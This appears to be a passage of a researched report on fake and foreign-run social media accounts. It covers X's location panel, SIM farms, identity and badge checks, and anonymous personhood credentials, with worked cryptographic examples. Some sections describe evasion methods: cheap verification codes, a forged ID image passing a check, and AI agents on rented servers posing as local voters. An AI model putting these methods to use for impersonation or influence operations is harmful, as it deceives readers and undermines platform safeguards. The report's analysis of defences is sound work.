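They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. For example, if the matched accounts had gone from 100 posts a week to 90 and the mismatched ones from 100 to 78, the researchers would attribute the gap between 90 and 78, a fall of about 13%, to the panel.

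The real result was 13.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.2% to 15.0%. The effect grew over the first four weeks and then held fairly steady. Accounts that X placed in Africa reduced their activity by 29.2% and those in Asia by 24.4%, but those in Europe showed no significant change. An American whose account shows up in Britain may have moved there, but Chuai and colleagues consider a move to Africa or Asia less likely. They therefore conclude that the panel mainly restrained people who had misrepresented their location.

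This is probably right, although hostility could produce a similar pattern. If users shown in Africa or Asia faced more abuse than those shown in Europe, honest emigrants would also have had a reason to post less. Replies pointing out a mismatch rose only from 0.1% to 0.7% of the replies that mismatched accounts received, but that count wouldn't include abuse that didn't mention the mismatch.

The effect also varied with an account's features and with what it had posted before the launch:

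| Feature of the account | Fall in activity with the feature | Fall without it, or with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about possible VPN use | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Paid "Blue Verified" badge | 4% | 21.4% |
| Past change of username | 21.8% | 8.3% |
| Cryptocurrency content | 25.7% | 13% |
| Scam content | 20.7% | 15.4% |
| Right-leaning content | 21.2% | 12.2% |

(Both VPN figures are higher than the overall 13.1% because these comparisons use only the 4,937 accounts with complete data.)

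The table suggests that many of these accounts were after money. Before the launch, clear scams averaged 1.7% of a mismatched account's posts and 0.2% of a matched account's. For cryptocurrency, the averages were 3.8% and 1.0%. Mismatched accounts also posted somewhat more misleading content, though they were less abusive. If looking American helps a scammer win trust, a panel showing that the account is run from elsewhere makes each post less profitable. Chuai and colleagues find more support for this explanation than for general embarrassment at being exposed.

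Mismatched accounts didn't differ significantly from matched accounts in their shares of left-leaning and right-leaning posts, even though the best-known accounts from the first weekend supported Trump. But the accounts that posted the most right-leaning content cut back more than the others. Chuai and colleagues think that political and commercial deception overlap, and that partisan posts sometimes help build an audience for a scam.

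Readers barely reacted. Reposts and replies per post fell by an estimated 1.2% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Mismatched accounts received 14.2% less total engagement, mainly because they posted less. Readers probably reacted so little because X shows the location on the profile, and people can read, share and answer a post without opening its author's profile.

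In the four weeks after the launch, mismatched accounts also sent 10.3% fewer replies to accounts in the United States, where they had claimed to live, while their replies to accounts elsewhere didn't change significantly. Abusive replies fell by 16.9% overall.

### How far to trust the result

The overall finding held up in other tests. Comparing only accounts with similar characteristics gave a fall of 13.5%, and using X's own post counts gave 12.7%. But X introduced the panel for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, and something else around the same time could have affected the two groups differently.

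Chuai and colleagues stress that a mismatch isn't proof of deception. People move, share accounts with colleagues or use a VPN for privacy. A language model read the location field, so some of the accounts may not have claimed to be American. A larger model the researchers used to check a sample agreed with about 84% of the country labels.

Suspensions may also have contributed to the fall in activity. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 125 of the 4,100 mismatched accounts, compared with 14 of the matched ones. X doesn't reveal when it suspended them, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel led to the suspensions. There were too few suspensions to explain most of the fall, but fear of being suspended might have made other users more careful.

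The sample also covers only accounts that claimed to be American and followed American politics, with equal numbers of matched and mismatched accounts by design. It therefore doesn't show how common false locations are on X or how much deceptive activity the panel prevented across the platform.

A larger gap is that people can hide their location without X detecting it. If the person behind the Ohio account sent all its traffic through an American address that isn't on X's list of proxies, the panel would show the United States without a warning, and Chuai and colleagues would have put the account in the matched group. The sharp fall among accounts with VPN warnings covers only people whose VPNs X recognised, and some of them may be Americans whose VPNs made them look foreign.

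An operator can also move to another platform. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that after platform bans, some users and communities rebuilt their networks on less regulated sites. Their own study collected posts only from X, so if an operator posted less there and more on another platform, showing the account's location would look like a success.

### False Americans a year later

The pro-China network that posed as American voters before the midterms was active on X nearly a year after the panel's launch. Graphika's *The #Americans* describes three sets of accounts, all of which relied on accounts with earlier histories, such as the former Philippine culture blog. Its clues included full-width punctuation marks, which suggest someone typing English on a Chinese-language keyboard, and engagement that came mostly from within each set.

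X can see more about its accounts than it publishes. In August 2026, it announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. A Clemson researcher cited by Stan (2026) in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* said that most of the accounts had no engagement.

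Even a platform's full records may not identify who is responsible. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) draws on years of analysing accounts that platforms removed. Twitter could see IP addresses, login patterns, device details and connections among accounts. This data might show convincingly that a network was operating from China, but not always who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

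Sometimes an account's location is correct but its principal is somewhere else. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 invents stories and uses social media influencers to spread them, much as a marketing company would. Linvill describes the method in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. He and his colleagues followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all discussion of him on X in the week after it appeared. If an influencer in Texas repeats such a story, the panel will correctly show the United States, and the reader will not learn of Russia's role.

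### People with good reasons to hide

Human Rights Watch objects in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* that X published people's locations without meaningful consent and gave them no way to opt out. It is especially concerned about transnational repression, in which governments pursue their critics abroad. If a journalist has fled to a neighbouring country and writes under a pseudonym, the government she fled could learn from the panel which country to search. If she uses a VPN to protect herself, X may add a public warning about that too.

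X lets users show a region instead of a country, so that "India" becomes "South Asia". Bier described this as protection for people in countries that punish speech, though the help text quoted by Social Media Today doesn't limit the option to them. According to Hackread, the setting also replaces the app store's country with a region. X shows the country by default, so the setting would make the journalist harder to find only if she knows about it. Even then, the region might reveal that she has left home.

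Human Rights Watch wants X to turn the feature off or let people opt out, and to assess the human rights risks. X could reasonably reply that impostors would be the first to opt out, but that doesn't justify showing the country by default, because a region is usually enough to contradict a false claim to live in Ohio. "Africa" was the fourth most common location among the mismatched accounts that Chuai and colleagues studied, and it exposed those accounts about as well as "Nigeria" would have.

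Showing only regions would make some lies harder to catch. A Russian account posing as Ukrainian, for example, might show the same region as real Ukrainian accounts. But if X showed regions by default, the panel would keep most of its value for detecting accounts posing as American, and exiles would have some protection without needing to find a setting.

### Where is an agent?

A person who posts from a phone is usually in the same place as the phone. An AI agent may run on a server in one country for an operator in a second country and a principal in a third. X sees only the address the traffic comes from, which may belong to the server or to a proxy somewhere else.

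This problem also arose with human operators when Weibo introduced its labels. The accounts of Bill Gates, Lionel Messi and Elon Musk showed locations in China, as VyprVPN's *China Censorship* recounts. The labels gave the location of the local public relations teams running the accounts rather than that of the account owners.

Agents make such gaps easier to create on purpose. The person behind the Ohio account could run the agent on a rented server in the United States. The panel would then probably show the United States, perhaps with a proxy warning if the server's address was on X's list. The server could be in any state, because X shows nothing more precise than a country.

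Software may also make fewer mistakes than a human team. Someone on a night shift can log in from a personal phone or forget to turn on a VPN. The app-store line on the supposed Scottish account is the sort of trace a phone leaves. An agent that posts through a web browser doesn't need a phone, and its operator can set it to use the same connection every time. The operator may still make a mistake when creating or checking the account, but if X relies on aggregated addresses, a few stray logins might not change the country on the panel.

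The panel can also show the wrong country for an honest agent, for the same reason. A food bank in Columbus might use an agent to answer questions on X, and the company that runs the agent might keep its servers in Ireland. The panel could then place the food bank's account in Ireland, while the false voter's agent, on its rented American server, would appear to be in the United States.

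## Verified identities: phone numbers, documents and badges

A platform would need evidence other than location to tell the Columbus food bank from the false voter, and it could ask both account holders to show who they are. The usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a code sent to a phone, a payment card, an identity document with a live picture of the user's face, and confirmation from an employer or a web domain. An employer's confirmation isn't always stronger than a passport, because it shows where someone works rather than who they are.

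| Check | What the user supplies | What the checker compares | What the site usually keeps | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | A number, then the code | The code sent and the code typed | The number | Usually nothing |
| Payment card | The card's details | The details and the bank's records | A reference to the card and its last four digits | Nothing, or a paid badge |
| Document and face | A photograph of the document and a live selfie | The document and known genuine designs; the selfie and the document's portrait | The result, and sometimes the name or birthdate | Nothing, or a badge |
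| Employer or domain | A work email address, a digital workplace ID or a web domain | The account and the employer's or domain's records | The employer or domain | Often the employer or domain itself |

### Codes sent to phones

When someone signs up, the site texts a short random code to their phone number and asks them to type it in. A match shows that the person could read a message sent to that number at that moment. Sites treat this as a sign of a separate human because most people have only one or two numbers.

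SIM farms undermine that assumption. These businesses keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receive the verification codes and sell them to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek at the University of Cambridge, tracked code prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* describes how researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They wanted vendors that published their prices and stock in a form that software could collect. A script gathers these figures for each combination of country and platform, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more codes for sale. If one vendor had 900 codes at 10 cents and another had 100 at $1, the weighted average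 would be 19 cents, compared with a simple average of 55 cents. The method depends on the vendors' own stock figures. The researchers also suspected some vendors of reselling codes from others, and kept some of those in reserve.

The price of a code varied widely between countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID.

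The price also depends on the platform. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. For an American number, The Jerusalem Post found prices of about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X on the researchers' dashboard. At $0.08 each, the codes for a thousand false Ohio voters on X would cost $80.

A verification code doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data showing that they belong to a business phone service, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. Even at a 21% success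 rate, a buyer needs only about five attempts per account on average, which cost 50 cents in total at 10 cents each. The greater risk to the buyer is that the platform later removes the account for some other reason. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals".

### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team also looked at the prices of codes for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The team found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

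Its explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign campaign needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account with a Russian number can post about an American election, and most readers will never know the number is Russian. The Ohio account has the same advantage on X.

This fits the pattern well, but we can't tell from the prices who was buying. One vendor told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Some of the extra demand may have come from ordinary political marketing. Platforms may also have tightened their checks before elections, which would raise prices even without new buyers.

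Governments can try to cut off the supply of verification codes. In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers, but vendors operating from Russia still sold codes for other countries' numbers. A national law is therefore likely to help most on services where users can see a number's country, because on other services a buyer can choose a number from a cheaper country.

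### Payment cards

To check a card, a site asks the bank that issued it whether the details are valid, sometimes by making a small temporary charge. The bank probably knows who its customer is, but it doesn't normally tell the site. The site learns that the card works and, in some countries, whether the billing address matches.

Stolen and prepaid cards can pass this check, and one person can hold several cards. A card leaves a trail that investigators may be able to follow, and a monthly fee makes a large network of accounts more expensive to run. But neither helps a reader find out whether the person behind an account lives in Columbus.

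### Identity documents and live faces

A document check relies on a government-issued identity document. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie or short video. Software reads the document, looks for signs of forgery and compares the portrait with the face in the selfie or video. The comparison produces a similarity score, and the user passes if it is above a threshold. A separate "liveness" check tries to establish that the camera is pointing at a living person rather than a photograph, mask or screen.

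Platforms often leave identity checks to another company. When LinkedIn introduced them in the United States in 2023, it used Clear, which verifies travellers at airports. According to the Miami Herald, users needed an American phone number and a government ID that matched the name on their profile. Reddit uses Persona where it has to check ages. According to the FIDO Alliance, Reddit keeps only the result and the user's birthdate, and Persona doesn't see what the user does on Reddit. This limits what either company knows, although whoever handles the documents might still leak them.

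An attacker can try to pass an identity check with an AI-generated picture of a passport that never existed and a deepfake video of a matching face. The attacker may show these fakes to the camera or replace the camera's video with a fake stream. In February 2024, a reporter at the news site 404 Media passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a picture from a website that sold images of fake documents for $15 each.

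That shows a cheap forgery can work, but not how often. *AI-driven disinformation*, a set of policy recommendations, cites a fivefold rise in digital identity forgeries over two years and $35 billion in losses from synthetic identity fraud in 2023. Neither figure measures how well the checks work. The number of known forgeries can rise because detection improves, and synthetic identity fraud, which combines real and invented personal details, long predates image generators. A fair test would report both how many forgeries a system accepts and how many genuine users it rejects, because a company can reduce either number by moving the threshold, which raises the other.

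Checking a passport's chip is a better defence against forgery than examining an image of the passport more closely. The chip holds data signed by the government that issued the passport, and a phone can read it. An AI model can generate a convincing image of a passport, but it can't produce that signature without the government's private key. The live face check is still necessary because a genuine passport may belong to somebody else.

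### Employers and web domains

LinkedIn can confirm where someone works by sending a message to their email address at the company's domain. An employer can also vouch for an employee directly by issuing a digital workplace ID through Microsoft's Entra service, which the employee then displays on LinkedIn. A fraudster would have to get hold of a work account or deceive the employer, which is usually harder than renting a phone number.

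Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users at the end of 2025, lets people use a web domain as their username. The domain's owner adds a record containing the account's identifier to the domain's settings or website, and Bluesky checks for it. Only someone who controls a newspaper's domain can add this record, so a reader who knows the newspaper's web address can recognise its real account.

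The check is informative only to the extent that readers recognize the domain. BetaNews' *Bluesky’s newly unveiled verification system is a unique and interesting approach* (2025) points out that anyone can buy any available domain. The false voter could register one with "Ohio" in it and pass, since the check confirms only that the account holder controls the domain. Many public figures also have no well-known website, as the *ATmosphere Report*, a newsletter about Bluesky and related services, noted. By April 2025, about 270,000 accounts had linked a domain, but too few of those accounts were prominent.

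### What a badge means

Platforms usually show the result of a check as a small symbol beside the user's name. A reader sees the same tick whether the platform examined a passport, confirmed an employer, judged the person famous or took a payment.

Twitter's blue check has had at least two meanings. For years, the company gave it free to public figures and organisations after confirming that their accounts were authentic. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the same symbol for $8 a month without checking the buyer's identity. Impostors bought it within days. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise for the confusion. Twitter suspended sales and brought the badge back in December.

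The badge helped impostors because readers had spent years learning its old meaning. A new symbol for paying customers would have carried much less authority.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* quotes the Commission's finding that "anyone can pay to obtain the 'verified' status" without X meaningfully checking who is behind the account. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission concluded this exposed users to scams, including impersonation fraud. The fine also covered failings in X's advertising records and in researchers' access to data.

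The decision faulted X for giving the impression that it had verified people when it hadn't. It doesn't oblige platforms to identify their users. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), by the Polish communications regulator UKE, explains that the law has no such requirement. A platform could comply by checking identities or by calling the badge something else.

### LinkedIn and Bluesky

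LinkedIn offers free verification to ordinary members, and more than 100 million had verified by late 2025, according to Social Media Today. A member can qualify with a government ID, a work email address or an education email address. All three lead to the same badge, but Igniting Business' *How to Get Verified on LinkedIn* explains that readers can click it to see which checks the member has completed.

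People who don't click on a LinkedIn verification badge may easily misread it. The North Carolina Bar Association warns its members that LinkedIn's education check shows that someone works for an educational institution, not that they earned a degree there. LinkedIn has also made workplace verification compulsory for people who list themselves as recruiters or executives, roles that are useful to a fraudster. This rule seems sensible because it requires proof of the specific claim that others will rely on.

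In 2026, as bots sent out job applications in bulk, LinkedIn gave recruiters a filter that shows only verified applicants. The verification badge shows that someone once passed a check, but a verified job seeker can still let an agent send hundreds of applications. The Job Insiders' *Do You Need to Have a Verified Profile on LinkedIn?* (2026) therefore overstates the badge's value in presenting it as a sign that "this is a real human".

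LinkedIn says that verified members get 60% more profile views (Help Net Security, *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles*). The badge may help, but people who verify are probably more active on the site to begin with.

Since April 2025, Bluesky has given a blue check to a much smaller group, the accounts it considers "authentic and notable". It also lets selected organisations, called Trusted Verifiers, issue checks themselves. *The New York Times*, for example, can verify its own journalists. Bluesky (2025) says its moderators review each of these decisions and that readers can tap the badge to see which organisation granted it.

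By the end of 2025, 4,327 Bluesky accounts had a badge, or about one in every 9,600. Bluesky had verified 3,567 of them directly, and 21 Trusted Verifiers had verified 777, with a small overlap. The verifiers listed in Bluesky (2026) include the European Commission, which had just fined X over X's badge.

An advantage of Bluesky's approach is that a newspaper knows better than a social network does who its reporters are. But Bluesky still chooses the verifiers that appear in its app, and the *ATmosphere Report* questions how much power it has given away. The scheme also doesn't help a voter in Columbus who isn't notable and doesn't work for a newspaper. LinkedIn's model could cover that voter, but the voter would have to give an ID to a checking company.

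### Who uses the account afterwards

An identity check at sign-up verifies only the person who completes it, and the account can change hands later, as the former Philippine culture blog apparently did.

The new user of an account may have bought it, in which case they don't need to pass any check the seller has already passed. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that open markets for ready-made accounts have kept growing since late 2024, and attributes much of the supply to email providers with weak fraud checks.

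An account's new user may also be someone who stole it. In April 2026, X said it would lock accounts the first time they posted about cryptocurrency, until the user passed verification. *Posting Crypto on X for the First Time?* (Kirui, 2026) describes this as a response to criminals who stole accounts through fake copyright notices and used them to promote scams. X's Nikita Bier predicted that the measure would "kill 99% of the incentive".

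Bier's figure is a guess, but it is a good idea to require fresh evidence when an account begins to behave like a stolen one. A thief who has only the password may well fail this check, though a buyer could pass it if the seller also handed over the phone number or email address.

Renting is harder to stop. Someone in Columbus could verify an account with her own passport and face, let a stranger use it for a monthly fee, and return whenever the platform asked for another selfie. Every check would correctly identify her. The platform could ban her from opening another account, which might deter her, but readers would still see a stranger's posts under a verified name.

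An account holder can log in and then let an AI agent run the account, with no change of owner, device or phone number. The food bank might do this openly. Its verification would still be useful because it identifies an organisation that is answerable for what the agent writes, but it wouldn't show which replies came from the agent.

### Asking for a person later on

A platform can repeat a sign-up check that has gone out of date. In 2018, Twitter's automated systems were already challenging about 10 million suspicious accounts a month, and the owner sometimes had to add a phone number (Fortune, 2018). Phone verification is now a weak test of whether a person is behind the account, because codes sell for a few cents.

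Reddit announced a newer version on 25 March 2026. The year before, researchers had secretly run AI accounts on the site and found them more persuasive than people. Social Media Today reported at the time that Reddit planned to start checking whether users were human. Under the 2026 policy, Reddit may ask an account to prove that a person is behind it if its behaviour looks automated, for example because it posts too quickly. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Reddit says such requests will be rare, and that it wants to confirm that an account belongs to a person without learning who that person is.

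Reddit prefers to begin with passkeys. A passkey is a private key stored on a phone, computer or small hardware device. Reddit sends a random number, and the device signs it after its owner touches a sensor or looks at the camera. Reddit then checks the signature with the matching public key. The owner's face or fingerprint data stays on the device.

Reddit acknowledges in its announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". One person could tap a phone for dozens of accounts, and an agent's owner could tap once and then let the agent continue alone. Even this limited evidence depends on the device requiring a touch, and software that manages its own keys might sign without one.

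For stronger evidence, Reddit is considering outside services that use biometrics to show that each user is a different person. It would use government ID only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia, and calls this the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" choice. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promises that no system will give Reddit a user's real identity or give a third party their Reddit username (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

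In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman says he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit "right now", whatever tools they are using. The policy doesn't try to keep AI writing off the site, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers would pass. The principal behind the Ohio account would also pass if he were at his desk when the request arrived.

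X has been stricter than Reddit, at least in public. In February 2026, Bier warned that accounts would probably be suspended "if a human is not tapping on the screen", even if their owners were only experimenting, according to Social Media Today. In July, he said X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. X inferred from how the accounts behaved that no person was operating them, whereas Reddit gives a suspicious account a chance to respond.

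That chance matters because the suspicion will sometimes be wrong. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a Reddit user who lost her Instagram account after Instagram's systems mistook her for a bot. She sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Reddit also plans to treat other users' complaints as evidence that an account may be a bot. People could use this to harass someone with unpopular opinions by reporting her until Reddit asks her to prove that she is human.

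## Proving that one is a person without saying who

Reddit wants to confirm that a user is human without learning which human. Checking a passport or scanning an eye reveals whose it is, but cryptographers have known since the 1980s how an issuer can do such a check, give the person a credential that vouches for them, and still be unable to recognise them when they use it.

### A blind signature in small numbers

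The issuer signs something it can't see. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

In the RSA signature system, an issuer publishes a modulus and a public exponent and keeps a private exponent secret. Suppose these are 33, 3 and 7. All arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The user wants a signature on the message 5, which stands for a random serial number.

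1. The user picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and raises it to the public exponent to get 8. She multiplies her message by this. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and she sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that she is entitled to a signature, for example by looking at her passport. It then raises 7 to its private exponent. The result is 823,543, which leaves 28, and the issuer returns the 28.
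3. The user divides 28 by her blinding factor and recovers 14, which is the signature on her message.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent. 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves 5.

This works because raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the original number modulo 33. The issuer's step therefore turned the hidden 8 back into 2, which the user then divided out. The remaining 14 is the signature the issuer would have produced by signing 5 openly.

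The issuer's records contain only the 7. A message of 2 with a blinding factor of 26 would also have produced 7, and so would many other pairs. When someone later presents 5 and 14, the issuer can confirm that the signature is its own but can't connect it to the user's visit. More computing power wouldn't help, because the 7 fits all of those messages equally well.

Anyone can factor a modulus of 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to calculate the private exponent, so real keys are much larger. The example in Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) uses a 2,048-bit modulus, which has about 617 digits.

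The arithmetic keeps the numbers from revealing who a user is, but timing can still do so. If an issuer signs only one message in a day and a site receives one signature that evening, it is easy to guess whose it is. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) points out that an issuer could also cheat by using a different key for each user. Users therefore need a way to check that everyone is getting the same key.

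### One pseudonym per site

A blind signature can't by itself limit people to one account each. If the issuer signs ten numbers for a user, she can open ten accounts on the same site. If it signs only one and she shows it everywhere, the sites can use it to link her activity. She needs a number that stays the same within each site but differs between sites.

Adler and colleagues suggest calculating a user's pseudonym on each site from a secret in her credential and the site's identity. As a toy example, suppose her secret is 6, a health forum's public number is 2 and a dating site's is 3. She raises each site's number to the power of her secret and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Her pseudonym is 18 on the forum (2⁶ = 64) and 16 on the dating site (3⁶ = 729). If she tries to open a second forum account with the same credential, she gets 18 again and the forum refuses. If the forum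 bans 18, she can't return with that credential. With numbers of realistic size, the two sites couldn't work out that her two pseudonyms belong to the same person.

She also has to prove that she knows the secret behind 18 without revealing it. She picks a random number, 3, and sends the forum 2³ = 8. The forum replies with a random challenge, 2. She multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number to get 15. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so she divides 15 by 11 and sends the remainder, 4. The forum then checks that 2⁴ equals 8 × 18² modulo 23, and both equal 16.

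An impostor could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The forum can't work out her secret from the 4, because it doesn't know her random number. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, since it convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a full system, the user also has to prove that the issuer approved her secret. In one design, the issuer publishes a list of keys, one for each person it has checked, and the user proves that her secret matches one of them without showing which one.

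### What a personhood credential requires

Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere, built their proposal on these methods. It requires that each issuer give a person only one credential and that nobody be able to link the holder's pseudonyms on different sites. To maintain the one-credential limit, issuers must also either make credentials expire or periodically recheck their holders, so that stolen and sold credentials stop working.

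To make sure nobody enrols twice, an issuer can check government documents, use biometrics such as iris scans, or ask people who are already enrolled to vouch for newcomers. Each method has a drawback. About 850 million people have no official identity document. Biometrics depend on scanning equipment that outsiders can't easily inspect. With vouching, someone who has two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each.

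In 2024, the group believed that AI could neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. The first helps only if the issuer requires an offline check. An issuer that accepts a photographed passport and a selfie over the internet can be fooled by the same forgeries that fool other document checks.

The group prefers several issuers, so that nobody has to depend on a single one. But a person who qualifies with three issuers can then open three accounts on a site that accepts all three. The group considers this tolerable because three accounts are much less useful for deception than a hundred.

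The group also lists four kinds of risk:

- **Access.** People without a credential could lose services they depend on, and older people may struggle with repeated checks.
- **Free expression.** People may fear that a credential will expose them even if it can't, and readers may dismiss anyone who doesn't have one. A hostile government could also stop its critics from getting them.
- **Power.** Issuers choose whom to enrol and large sites choose which issuers to accept, possibly for their own benefit.
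- **Attack and error.** An issuer could secretly create extra credentials, a dishonest site could trick users into uploading their IDs, and criminals could steal or buy credentials.

If an issuer keeps no record of who holds which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel when someone loses her phone. Keeping a record would solve this, but a thief or a government might want that information. Short expiry dates ease the problem, but everyone then needs more frequent checks.

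### World ID

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, formerly part of a project called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led its development. Two of the personhood proposal's lead authors worked at OpenAI, though the proposal states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

To get the strongest form of World ID, a person looks into a device called an Orb, which scans her iris and converts the scan into an encrypted code, as The Paypers reports. The system compares these codes to reject anyone who has already enrolled. According to Adler and colleagues, the project had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, while Proof of Humanity, another system, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. World has published the Orb's designs, but this doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows them.

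Regulators in several countries investigated the project, and some restricted its data collection, saying it broke local law. Some of these restrictions had ended by August 2024. The regulators' concern is understandable because a person whose iris data is stolen cannot replace the iris as they would a password.

The iris scan stops one person from enrolling twice, but it doesn't stop her from selling or renting her World ID afterwards. The project's link to a cryptocurrency may make this worse, because someone who enrolled mainly for the money might have little use for the ID and be willing to sell or rent it cheaply. Requiring fresh scans would make selling harder but, as with the rented account in Columbus, it wouldn't stop renting.

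Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential verify many accounts. Services that pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs for bots are a precedent. A strict limit on accounts per credential should make credentials more expensive, since each seller has only one to offer and loses her own access by selling it. This is plausible for people who use many sites that ask for a credential, but someone who uses none of them loses almost nothing by selling.

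### Privacy Pass

World ID is meant to show that each user is a different person, while Privacy Pass shows only that a user has already passed some check. Its developers created Privacy Pass in 2018 because people using Tor, a network that hides IP addresses, kept running into CAPTCHAs from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects many websites. A user solves one CAPTCHA and receives several blind-signed tokens, each with its own random serial number. Her browser can then use a token instead of solving another CAPTCHA. The site checks the signature and confirms that the serial number hasn't been used before.

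According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company's systems handle billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Apple also uses Privacy Pass in its Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, which verify that the user has an approved Apple device.

AI companies could hand out tokens too. In Cloudflare's example, an AI platform allows each user 100 tokens an hour. A pizzeria's website could then accept orders from the platform's agents without letting one user's agent flood it with requests. Without such a limit, the website might have to block the whole platform, including users with ordinary orders.

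The tokens have several limits. Getting 1,000 of them takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic between the user and the issuer. A site that catches someone misbehaving can refuse the request but can't cancel her remaining tokens. The issuer's name can also reveal that the user has visited a particular website. Because sites can't trace a token back to its user, a new issuer has no easy way to show that its users behave well.

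Two newer designs fix some of these problems. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the user contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of visits to each site, including several at the same time. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a hidden balance. If the balance is 20 credits and a visit uses 1, the site checks that the balance is sufficient and returns a new token with 19 credits, without learning either balance. The site can cut off a user who misbehaves by not returning a token. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents.

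The basic versions of both designs require the site to hold the issuer's private key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on sites that use Cloudflare, unless developers adopt a more resource-intensive version.

### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). The project would let many kinds of organisations vouch for users and let each site choose which of them to trust. Mozilla (2026) describes a design with two kinds of token. Suppose someone who uses a VPN visits an Ohio newspaper's site for the first time:

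1. Her VPN company has already given her browser some Endorsements, because she pays for a subscription. The design calls the company an Anchor. An email provider or an online shop could also be one.
2. The newspaper accepts Endorsements from several Anchors. Her browser spends one and receives a Credential that works only with the newspaper. The newspaper learns that one of its chosen Anchors vouched for her, but not which.
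3. On each visit, her browser shows the Credential, and the newspaper learns only whether its hidden balance is high enough. It can raise the balance if she behaves well, or lower it if she seems to be copying the whole site.

In this example, the newspaper is also the Moderator, which sets the limits. A separate company could do this for many sites.

The Endorsements depend on scarcity. A subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs anyone else, so a bot operator who needs a thousand has to pay for a thousand. Unlike a personhood credential, PACT never establishes that the user is human or that two users are different people.

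Because the Anchor must stay hidden, the newspaper cannot give more access to customers of a careful bank than to users of a free email service. The difference would reveal which Anchor had vouched for them. The newspaper therefore has to start everyone at a level of access that is safe for the weakest Anchor on its list. Mozilla hopes to identify bad Anchors by having browsers send encrypted reports, which special software would combine into a score for each Anchor without exposing any single user.

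A newspaper can refuse an Endorsement that someone has already used there. But a person with ten unused Endorsements could still get ten Credentials, so Anchors would have to issue Endorsements sparingly.

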